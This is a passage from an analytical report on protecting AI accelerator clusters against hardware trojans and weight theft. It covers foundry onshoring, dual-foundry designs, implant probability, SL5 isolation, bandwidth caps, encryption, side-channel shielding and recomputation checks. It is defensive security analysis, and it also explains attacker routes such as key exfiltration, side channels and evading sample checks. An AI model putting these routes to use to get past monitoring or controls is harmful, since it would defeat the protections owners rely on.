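In July 2026, TSMC made some of the first dies for Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, in Phoenix, according to *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). The table shows the path of one of these dies to a server. "Probably" marks an inference from how the companies usually work.

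| Step | Where it happens | What the move to Arizona changed |
|---|---|---|
| Design and layout | Nvidia | Nothing |
| Mask data and masks | Probably TSMC in Taiwan | Probably nothing |
| Wafers | TSMC in Phoenix | A new plant with new staff |
| Wafer test | To confirm | To confirm |
| HBM | Mainly South Korea | Nothing |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC in Taiwan, perhaps with subcontractors | Nothing |
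| Final test, settings and any keys | Probably Taiwan | Probably nothing |
| Server assembly | Foxconn in Houston or Wistron in Dallas, among others | Nothing, since these plants can also use dies from Taiwan |

The owner still has to trust TSMC in Taiwan, and now its Phoenix plant as well. The dies also cross the Pacific twice, once for packaging and once on the way to Texas, which adds one more journey on which somebody could swap or steal them.

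Packaging will probably move next. TSMC has started building a packaging plant in Arizona and wants it to offer CoWoS before 2029, Nellis and Cherney reported for Reuters in April 2026. Amkor, a large American packaging company, aims to start packaging chips in nearby Peoria by early 2028. The planned cost of its campus has risen from $2 billion to about $12 billion, according to The Next Web's *Amkor is taking its Arizona chip packaging campus to $12bn*, and Nvidia has prepaid $1.5 billion towards future capacity. Amkor warns that it might build the campus late, over budget or not at all.

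Amkor would also have to be trusted more than it is now if it took over mounting the dies and memory on their shared base. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy packaging and testing from Amkor, so Nvidia's customers may have little say in which company does the work. An earlier agreement mentioned CoWoS, but Tom's Hardware's *Amkor and TSMC team up for advanced packaging in the U.S* noted that it was unclear whether this included CoWoS-L, the version that Blackwell uses.

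Even after SK Hynix opens its Indiana plant, the dies in its memory stacks will come from South Korea, and some of the base dies will probably come from Taiwan. Saleem overlooks this in writing that TSMC need only move CoWoS for AI chips to be produced end to end in the United States.

### What an attacker would find different

Where the mask data is prepared matters more than where the chips are made, because two plants that print from the same data would share any implant in it. Moving only wafer production helps against tampering inside the plant, such as a changed process setting or a swapped mask. To reduce the risk of a fleet-wide implant, TSMC would have to prepare the data separately in Arizona or let Nvidia's staff check the corrected data before anyone writes a mask.

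A company that runs the same process in two countries has good reasons to let its experts in one diagnose faults in the other remotely. The owner needs to know whether engineers in Taiwan can only read data from the Phoenix machines or can also change settings and files, because the distance between the plants gives little protection if they can make changes. A buyer could ask for a list of every account outside the plant with permission to make changes, and for someone in Phoenix to approve each one.

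**Staff and process recipes.** TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona. Press reports in 2024 put the workforce at about 2,200, around half of them from Taiwan. Hiring locally makes it harder for a government in Asia to threaten employees' families, but it doesn't prevent bribery. New staff also know less about what normal production looks like, so they may be worse at noticing something odd. The process recipes come from Taiwan, so Phoenix engineers may accept an unexplained change if headquarters sends it.

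Putting a plant in another company's building doesn't necessarily change this either. According to Wallstreetcn's account of TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, TSMC was discussing using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but insisted that it would have to run any shared plant.

**Law.** American investigators can search a plant in Phoenix and question its staff without another government's help. Federal computer-crime law also allows up to ten years in prison for deliberately damaging data without authorisation, twice the maximum under the Taiwanese provision described earlier. But investigators would still need Taiwan's cooperation to trace an altered file to headquarters.

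On the NSA's scale, TSMC stays in the easiest grade for access wherever its plants are, because it is foreign-owned. Intel would be harder for a foreign government to command, since it is American and does its own process development and much of its packaging in the United States. The comparison is different for a European or Gulf buyer, because the US government has power over any plant on its territory and took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025.

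The memory plants would change less. In Indiana, SK Hynix would stack dies already designed and made in South Korea, so the move would affect only stacking and perhaps testing. Micron, an American company, would make the dies themselves in Idaho, but accelerator owners would benefit only if Micron used those dies in HBM and their accelerator's designer bought that HBM.

### Making one design at two foundries

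Nvidia could have both TSMC and Samsung make the same accelerator instead of moving TSMC's production. It would reuse the chip's source code, but each foundry has its own standard cells, memory blocks and design rules. Engineers would have to place and wire the chip again, replace some licensed circuits, repeat the timing checks and order another mask set.

Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9, the processor in its 2015 iPhones. Samsung's version measured about 96 square millimetres and TSMC's about 104.5, and both ran the same software. Tesla is doing something similar with AI5, its self-driving chip. Musk said in 2025 that the two versions would differ slightly because TSMC and Samsung translate designs into physical form differently. Samsung finished designing its version in July 2026, according to *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026). So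 the approach works at 2nm at least as far as a finished layout, though AI5 is a different kind of product from a data-centre accelerator with HBM.

The added cost per chip depends mostly on how many chips the designer sells. The consultancy IBS has estimated that designing a new chip costs about $590 million at 3nm and $725 million at 2nm. Suppose a second version costs only $300 million because the source code already exists. That adds $3,000 to each accelerator if the designer sells only enough for the example cluster, but $100 if it sells three million. A company as large as Nvidia could afford this, although its best layout engineers would probably be working on the next product.

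Delay could be a bigger problem. If the designer releases a new accelerator every year and the second version takes 15 months, that version arrives after the next accelerator. The designer can avoid this by developing both versions together, but it must then commit to the second foundry before knowing what its yields will be. Buyers might also have to accept that one version is slower or uses more power.

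Having two versions lets an owner compare their answers. If the arithmetic circuits come from the same source code and the software adds numbers in the same order, the results should match exactly. Suppose the owner repeats a randomly chosen 1% of the work on the other version. If a trojan in one of them has corrupted *n* separate pieces of work, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

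The chance of catching at least one corrupted piece is 63% if there are 100 and 95% if there are 300, and the check uses about 1% of the cluster's computing time. It can't detect a trojan that copies keys or waits for a shutdown signal, because the answers stay correct. It also misses any trojan already in the source code, since both versions would give the same wrong answer. Neither chip can serve as a clean reference for microscope inspection or power measurements, because the two differ everywhere for legitimate reasons.

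A second foundry would also make the threat of exposure more credible. Customers who already have a working version elsewhere can cut their orders from a suspect foundry much sooner, if the other has spare capacity, because the designer doesn't need to spend months preparing a replacement layout. But two foundries would then hold the chip's complete layout, which doubles the number of places where someone could steal it.

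### Mixing designs

An owner could also buy accelerators from different designers, made at different foundries. This also protects against a trojan in one designer's source code, and the owner doesn't have to pay for a redesign. The owner pays for extra software work instead, because engineers have to adapt and tune each model for two kinds of chip. The two designs also round numbers differently, so small errors are harder to catch by comparing the chips' answers.

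In 2026, it is hard to find two designs that are really separate, since TSMC makes most of the obvious alternatives to Nvidia's accelerators too. The alternatives may also use the same HBM, licensed circuits and design software. An owner who wants independence should check which plants help make each chip before paying for a second set of software.

| Policy | Shared points that remain | Main added cost | Added points of entry |
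|---|---|---|---|
| Move one supplier | Source code, probably mask data, and the parent company | The new plants, partly at public expense | Phoenix staff and the extra journey |
| Same design at two foundries | Source code and perhaps HBM | A second layout and mask set | Another foundry and its test floors |
| Different designs from different plants | Perhaps HBM, licensed circuits and design software | Two sets of software | Another designer and its foundry |

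### Splitting the example cluster

Suppose there is a 5% chance that any given mask set contains an implant. The number is only for illustration. If all 100,000 accelerators come from one mask set, there is a 5% chance that every one of them is compromised. If the owner buys half from each of two foundries, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one version has an implant is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

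The chance that both have one is 0.05², or 0.25%. The split therefore makes the cluster almost twice as likely to contain an implant somewhere, but only a twentieth as likely to have implants throughout.

| How the owner buys | Any implant | Half the fleet | Whole fleet | Average number altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from one foundry at 5% | 5% | – | 5% | 5,000 |
| Half each from two foundries at 5% | 9.75% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 5,000 |
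| Half each, but the second foundry is at 15% | 19.25% | 18.5% | 0.75% | 10,000 |
| Half each from two TSMC plants, with partly shared risk | 7% | 3.9% | 3% | 5,000 |

The last row assumes a 3% chance that someone alters mask data used by both plants and adds about 2% at each plant, so each plant's total is still 5%. Splitting an order between Taiwan and Arizona would then reduce the chance of a fleet-wide implant only from 5% to 3%.

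Whether the split is worthwhile depends on what the attacker wants. Let *p* be the risk for each mask set, and *h* the harm from an implant in half the fleet, as a share of the harm from one in all of it. With one foundry the expected harm is *p*. With two equally risky, independent foundries it is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*h* + *p*². The split is better when

2*p*(1 − *p*)*h* + *p*² < *p*, which simplifies to *h* < ½

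The rule holds for any *p* between 0 and 1, so the owner can use it without knowing how likely tampering is, but must know that the risks at the two foundries are about equal. With the riskier second foundry in the table, splitting production helps only if *h* is below about 23%.

For a trojan that copies keys, *h* could be close to 1, because one compromised accelerator may give the attacker what it needs. The split would then nearly double the expected harm. In a shutdown, if the owner can keep half the cluster running, a three-month training run might take six months, which could be far less than half as bad as losing the whole cluster in a crisis. But *h* would be much higher if one training run spanned both halves and the owner had no way to continue it on one half.

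If production were split between two foundries, an attacker who wanted to stop the whole cluster would have to compromise both and keep both operations secret. But an attacker who needed only a few keys could target whichever foundry had weaker controls. The case for splitting production is therefore strongest for owners who mainly fear a shutdown, and weak for those who mainly fear theft.

### Security of supply or security of chips

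Governments' own descriptions of onshoring suggest that it is mainly about supply. The Commerce Department's release describes investment, jobs and domestic manufacturing, and TSMC says it is responding to demand from American customers. An earthquake, a blockade or a war in Taiwan could stop nearly all production of frontier accelerators. A working plant in Phoenix would reduce the disruption even if TSMC ran it the same way as its plants in Taiwan. A buyer who wants to prevent tampering needs other protections, such as control over mask data and keys, which the investment figures don't measure.

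The US government has treated the two problems separately. In 2024 it awarded Intel up to $3 billion under the Secure Enclave programme to make chips for defence and intelligence customers. There would have been less reason to fund a separate programme if making chips in the United States were enough.

Supporters of onshoring can reply that manufacturing in the United States makes other protections possible. American auditors could visit without notice, investigators could seize records before anyone deleted them, and the government could make background checks a condition of a subsidy. If China took control of Taiwan, it still would not control plants in Arizona. And an owner who finds a trojan can remove the affected chips sooner if a secure supply of replacements is available.

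The reply is right about what a plant in Arizona could offer, but most of those benefits depend on terms that somebody still has to negotiate. In its next large order, a buyer with enough influence could ask for mask data to be prepared or independently checked in the United States, for no unsupervised changes from abroad, and for keys to be generated after the chip leaves the test floor. Without such terms, the Arizona plant is worth paying extra for as insurance against losing production in Taiwan, but it doesn't justify relaxing any other check on the chips.

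## Designing clusters that limit harm from untrusted chips

An owner can also assume that some of the cluster's chips are compromised, and design the cluster so that it limits what those chips can send out or receive and keeps working if they fail. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public plan of this kind. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest of five levels that RAND, an American research organisation, defined in 2024 for protecting model weights.

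Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker equivalent to about 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public research. The attacker has years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. An operation that size could afford any of the foundry attacks described above. Their SL5 standard is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip features. The non-profit task force behind it wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

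### No outside connection

The SL5 network has no link to the internet, though it can span several sites joined by encrypted lines. It contains *Weight Enclaves*, isolated zones for the machines that handle a protected model's weights. Only tested and signed code runs in these zones, and nobody can write and run programs interactively there.

Isolation stops an outsider from activating a trojan with a network packet, and stops a compromised NIC from sending stolen data directly to the attacker. It does not stop a trojan that activates on a timer. A trigger could also arrive in training data, much of which comes from the public internet. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to be held in a physically separate area and screened for content that would mislead a model, but screeners can't search for a trojan's trigger pattern without knowing what it is.

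The main burdens are staffing and buildings. Two staff with security clearances must be present whenever anyone is in the secure area, and wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Each enclave has to fit in one building, which may rule out training a model across several sites. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and recommends starting with small pilots that run finished models. For comparison, the racks in the example cluster would cost about $5.6 billion at $4 million each.

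### A physical cap on outgoing data

An isolated enclave still has to send results to the researchers who use it. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware on its boundary to limit the outgoing data rate, so that stealing the weights takes too long even if every other protection fails. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because they are terabytes in size, which makes them impossible to memorise and hard to send out unnoticed.

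*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* credits the idea of upload limits to Greenblatt (2024). That 2025 paper also warns that thieves can probably compress weights to about one bit per parameter, so an owner should set the cap by the compressed size:

cap = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ time the model stays valuable

The two-trillion-parameter model from earlier takes up 2.3 trillion bits when compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter. If it stays valuable for two years, the cap is 2.3 trillion bits ÷ 63 million seconds, or about 36 kbit/s. The table compares this cap with two others. The last column assumes uncompressed text at 48 bits per word.

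| Cap | Theft at 1.15 bits per parameter | Theft at 0.1 bits per parameter | Text that can leave each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kbit/s | 24 years | 2 years | 5 million words |
| 36 kbit/s | 2 years | 64 days | 65 million words |
| 1 Mbit/s | 27 days | 2 days | 1.8 billion words |

A cap of 36 kbit/s would let 1,300 researchers each receive 50,000 words a day, which seems workable for a lab's internal use. But if the unproven compression to 0.1 bits per parameter works, a model's weights could leak out under this cap in only two months, and a cautious owner would choose 3 kbit/s. Thiergart and colleagues do not commit to specific numbers.

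Caps at different sites also add up. If four enclaves hold the same model and each can send 36 kbit/s, a thief can collect a quarter of the weights from each and finish in six months instead of two years. The owner should therefore set one total for all copies of a model and divide it among the sites.

The cap doesn't slow work inside the enclave, but it prevents the owner from moving the model by network, since an uncompressed copy would take 14 years to leave. Thiergart and colleagues propose that staff carry encrypted drives for larger transfers. Brown and colleagues also suggest limiting transfers between parts of the system, which could stop a compromised server from collecting all the weights. That is harder in training, where accelerators have to exchange huge amounts of data.

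### Encryption before the NIC

Thiergart and colleagues want data to be encrypted before it reaches the accelerator, and want the accelerator to encrypt it again before the server can read it. Accelerators would also encrypt everything they send each other. An implant in a NIC, switch or server processor would then have access only to encrypted data. If the encryption also authenticates the data, the receiving accelerator would detect any change.

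Encryption also makes some triggers useless. An attacker who hides a pattern in a training document can't predict how it will look after encryption with a secret key, so the pattern wouldn't activate a trojan in a switch. But packet addresses, sizes and timing stay visible and could still carry a signal. Encryption also can't stop a compromised NIC or switch from dropping the data.

The cost in speed depends on the network. Encryption would stop Nvidia's NVLink switches from adding up results in transit, because they have to read the numbers to do that. If the accelerators do the adding themselves by passing partial sums around a ring, each of the 72 in a rack sends

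2 × 71/72 ≈ 1.97

times the data instead of sending it once. An owner who encrypts this traffic therefore nearly doubles what each accelerator sends for that operation, or has to trust the switches.

Current chips don't meet all these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, so the owner has to trust that processor too. They advise labs to negotiate with chip companies before a chip's architecture is settled, because new security features take years to develop.

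### Why the accelerator has to see the data

Encryption can't protect the weights from the accelerator that uses them. Suppose the accelerator has to multiply a weight of 3 by an input of 5. If both numbers arrive encrypted with AES, multiplying the encrypted values doesn't give an encrypted 15. The chip has to decrypt the numbers first, and a trojan near the multiplier can then read or change them. The HBM beside the accelerator usually holds unencrypted data as well.

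Confidential computing processes data inside a protected area of a chip, which protects data and model weights from the server's operator and from other software. RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends it for models that need either of the two highest security levels, according to Irregular, an AI security company. But it doesn't remove the risk from a compromised chip. Sensitive data still has to be unencrypted during computation, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, so the owner has to trust the chip more. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, but it typically slows the work by a factor of thousands or more, which rules it out for a frontier model.

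Against a hostile accelerator, an owner therefore has to rely on devices outside it.

### Two encryptors and simple boundary chips

Data travelling between sites passes through network encryptors, separate devices that encrypt all traffic on the line. Thiergart and colleagues require at least two in series, from different suppliers, at each connection. If one leaks its key, an eavesdropper still has to get through the other's encryption.

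"Different suppliers" here means different companies making the boxes, and they could easily buy chips from the same foundry. An owner worried about foundries should therefore ask where each encryptor's main chip is made. Using two encryptors in a row also makes sabotage easier, because either one can cut the line. The expense is modest for a few lines between buildings, but this approach would be impractical for the 225,000 NICs inside the cluster.

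The device that enforces the bandwidth cap matters even more, because an implant there could remove the cap. Limiting a line to 36 kbit/s is simple enough for a chip made on an old process. Such a chip could come from a foundry that makes nothing else in the cluster, and its owner could inspect it. In the microscope study by Puschner and colleagues, photographing 2.09 square millimetres of a 90nm chip took 34 hours. At that rate, a 5-square-millimetre limiter would take about 81 hours. An accelerator die would take three and a half years at the rate measured on a 28nm chip.

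Thiergart and colleagues require a second supplier for encryptors but not for the limiter. Connecting two limiters from different foundries in series would be a cheap improvement. Thiergart and colleagues also mention the US Trusted Foundry programme, which private companies can use only for government contracts. The limiter is small, so it would be a good candidate if the government opened the programme to AI labs.

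RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) extends the use of simple boundary hardware in a design for data centres that run trained models. The design uses data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, typically by placing a light source on one side and a detector on the other. It also calls for mathematical proof that critical parts behave as specified. RAND thinks such centres could be built with existing technology, but their fixed software and limited connections suit them more to national security and emergency work than to general use.

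Small chips are adequate at the cluster's boundary because little data passes there. The Foundation for American Innovation found that networks between accelerators inside a cluster have no points where existing security tools could inspect traffic, and that monitoring may be infeasible at the speed of those networks.

### Recomputing samples on other hardware

A cluster that lets almost no data out can still produce wrong answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, describes checks for clusters whose hardware the inspector doesn't trust. The cluster first commits to a record of its work, for example by storing a hash of each result. Inspectors then pick random samples of that work and repeat them on several different trusted machines. Because inspectors pick the samples after the cluster commits, a hostile chip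 can't give correct results only for the work they will check.

The trusted machines need chips made from different masks, since a second copy of the same accelerator would repeat the same wrong answer. Repeating 1% of the example cluster's work would take about 1,000 accelerators of equal speed, or 5,000 chips a fifth as fast. Part of that expense would be worthwhile even if no chips were compromised. According to Guo and Tomlinson, many defective chips pass today's factory tests and later give incorrect results without warning, and Google already uses software checks, hardware screening and redundancy to deal with them.

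Recomputing a 1% sample of the work finds frequent corruption quickly, as calculated earlier for second foundries, but it has a 99% chance of missing a single wrong answer. The owner could recompute all of the most important work, such as code that a model writes for the lab's own security systems. A trojan could also hide small changes among the rounding differences between two chip designs. Recomputing can't find copied keys or a dormant shutdown circuit, because it only compares answers.

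### Shielding

A bandwidth cap limits only the data sent over the cables it covers. Chips also give off radio waves and cause small changes in power use, and an implant or malicious software can turn these into a signal. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) cites BitJabber, an attack that used ordinary computer memory as a transmitter to send 100 kbit/s through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. That is nearly three times the 36 kbit/s cap, though the attacker needs a receiver nearby.

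The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the maximum rate of any such channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the available range of frequencies, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. To limit a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kbit/s, the signal must be more than a million times weaker than the noise. The defender can block the signal with metal and filters, or mask it with deliberate noise. MIRI proposes both, at an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 in materials for every eight racks. For the example cluster, that is about $6 million to $26 million, or up to half a percent of the price of the racks.

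The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built a prototype. It leaves out guards and inspectors, and assumes that defenders can tolerate a leak of a few kilobits per second. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter and require racks that weaken signals ten-billion-fold between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, though they list the necessary level of shielding as an open question. Getting power, cooling air and cables into such a rack without opening a gap is difficult.

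Shielding slows the theft of weights enough for the cap to matter, and it can block radio signals meant to activate a trojan. It protects keys much less well. MIRI mentions a magnetic channel that carried 40 bits per second over 1.5 metres through a metal cage, enough to send a 256-bit key in about six seconds. Only guards and searches can keep a receiver from getting that close.

### Keeping the cluster running after a shutdown command

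Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failing daily, sometimes hourly, and suggest recomputing only the part of a training step that a failed machine lost. That doesn't help if an implant across the fleet stops all the machines at once, so useful spare capacity has to use chips made from different masks.

Network switches are the cheapest place to start. The example cluster has about 4,700 of them. At an assumed $100,000 each, a complete second set with a different design would cost $470 million, about 8% of the price of the racks. The owner could instead build two parallel networks from the beginning, each with half the switches and its own switch design. Losing one network would halve the bandwidth without stopping the cluster. This option needs few extra switches, but engineers would have to run two kinds of network.

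A full set of spare accelerators would double the cluster's price. Keeping the previous generation as spares instead of selling it is cheaper, and those chips come from older masks, so tampering with only the new masks would not affect them. The older chips would be slower, however. Designers also reuse circuits between generations, so an attacker who altered a shared circuit in both generations could disable both sets.

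An owner could also use the quarantine for outside data to detect a shutdown pattern. One rack would process every batch a day before the rest of the cluster did, using the same kind of network. If a batch contained the pattern, only that rack would fail, and the owner would know which batch to examine. The rack costs $4 million, less than 0.1% of the total. This method would miss a trojan that waited a week after seeing its pattern or one that ran on a timer.

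### What the supply-chain controls would catch

Someone who alters a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that defeats the protections inside the chip, including its memory isolation and attestation. But the backdoor can't raise a cap that a separate, uncompromised device enforces. Thiergart and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about their own design when they say that such backdoors can "bypass all other security mechanisms".

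The proposed supply-chain controls would catch fakes and careless suppliers more reliably than they would catch a trojan inserted at a foundry. Labs would keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by importance, buy from several where the market allows, and pass security requirements down to subcontractors. They would inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. They would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the server can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

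A chip with a dormant trojan would pass this test. If someone had altered the signature check to accept one forged signature, as described earlier, the chip would still reject a million unsigned files. The test is useful for confirming that the features work, but to look for trojans the lab would also need the designer to photograph a chip from each new mask set and compare it with the layout. The lab could ask for this in the contract that specifies the security features.

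Device identity has a similar weakness. Anyone on the test floor who copied a key written into a chip during manufacturing could forge that chip's identity, though Thiergart and colleagues describe such keys as an "unforgeable identity". A key that the chip generates after delivery would fit their threat model better.

Guo and Tomlinson wrote NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, in July 2026 to prepare for later security guidelines. It covers only the computing environment.

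| | SL5 draft | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | About 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion | A range from criminals to states, with no stated size |
| Outside connection | None | A gateway for outside users |
| Limit on outgoing data | Required for enclaves, without a number | An option for some high-security centres |
| Hardware supply chain | Supplier controls and sample tests | Listed as a threat, with controls left to separate work |
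| Buildings and staff | Covered | Out of scope |
| Power and cooling systems | Partly covered | Out of scope |

In their draft, Guo and Tomlinson name hardware backdoors as a threat and describe the AI hardware supply chain as concentrated and poorly secured. One of their main remedies is a hardware root of trust, which they call "inherently trusted". This helps against someone who tampers with firmware after delivery, but a malicious foundry could compromise the root of trust itself. A buyer who followed the draft would still need another defense against that threat.

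More guidance is coming. The programme NIST (2026) published for a July 2026 workshop included talks on SL5, a RAND standard for the lower level SL3, and a broader NIST framework, as well as a group session on the supply chain.

### What remains in the example cluster

If the owner of the example cluster adopts all these measures with a cap of 36 kbit/s, stealing the weights would take two years at the compression that Brown and colleagues demonstrated on a small model. An attacker could still steal a 256-bit key in seven milliseconds.

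In an isolated cluster, a thief can't use most stolen keys from outside. The dangerous keys are those that protect data leaving the building. If the owner moves a model on an encrypted drive, a spy who steals the drive and receives its key gets all the weights despite the cap. The owner can reduce this risk by using a new key for each drive and splitting the key between two non-accelerator devices from different suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues already want two people to approve operations on weights.

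Research ideas also take little data to describe. At 48 bits per word, a 10,000-word description of a new training method would take 13 seconds to leak. A trojan couldn't write such a description, but malicious software that it let in might copy an existing one. RAND considers such ideas much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories.

Sabotage could still escape the samples if it is rare or small enough. The owner would probably notice if a model got much worse, but not if it was sabotaged to make a mistake a few times a year.

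A shutdown would be much harder to arrange. In the earlier worked example, a 20% chance of success made the attack worth 3 units, after subtracting 12 for the risk of discovery and 5 for the cost. If isolation and the tripwire rack cut that chance to an assumed 5%, the attack is worth 5 − 12 − 5 = −12 units. It is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 17%. The owner therefore only has to make a shutdown unreliable, as long as the attacker still fears discovery. A trojan on a timer doesn't need a signal, but the attacker has to choose the date years ahead.

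### Services for outside users

Most AI companies earn their money by serving outside customers, and a cluster that does so can't be fully isolated or use a tight cap on outgoing data. If each of the 100,000 accelerators produced 1,000 tokens a second at 32 bits per token, the cluster would send out 3.2 Gbit/s, about 90,000 times the 36 kbit/s cap. A cap high enough for this traffic would also let the compressed weights out in 12 minutes. Compressing the text tenfold would allow a lower cap, but the weights could still get out in two hours.

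One reply is that the most valuable models may not need many outside users. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a lab close to automating its own AI research, where much of a model's value comes from internal work. Researchers there could keep the model's long reasoning in the enclave and release only conclusions, or short plans for less capable models to carry out.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes something similar for public services. In its layered design, customers talk to a less capable gateway model, which sends short questions to the strongest model and writes the full reply itself. If each answer from the strongest model took 100 bits, a 36 kbit/s cap would allow 360 answers a second, or 31 million a day. That could support a sizeable specialist service. The replies, though, would be only as good as the gateway model could make them with 100 bits of help, which might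 be enough to choose between two diagnoses but not to write a long program.

A company that wants to offer its strongest model directly has weaker protections. Rinberg and colleagues recommend that servers send messages only in reply to outside requests, which stops an implant from sending data on its own. They would also check customers' identities and monitor the model's output, to make it harder for a thief to collect hidden data through many accounts. They report that Anthropic limits outgoing data.

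These cluster designs don't stop customers from using a model's ordinary replies to copy it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that attackers can slowly recover approximate weights through a public interface, or train a copy on the model's answers. Neither method needs a hardware implant, so a thief who only wants a similar model has an easier option than tampering at a foundry.

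The objection therefore applies to clusters that serve the public, but not to training clusters, which can stay isolated while a company serves its released models elsewhere. That separation protects a model's weights only until release, when the company copies them to an ordinary serving cluster and a thief will target that cluster instead. This reduces the delay from the cap from two years to the months between training and launch.
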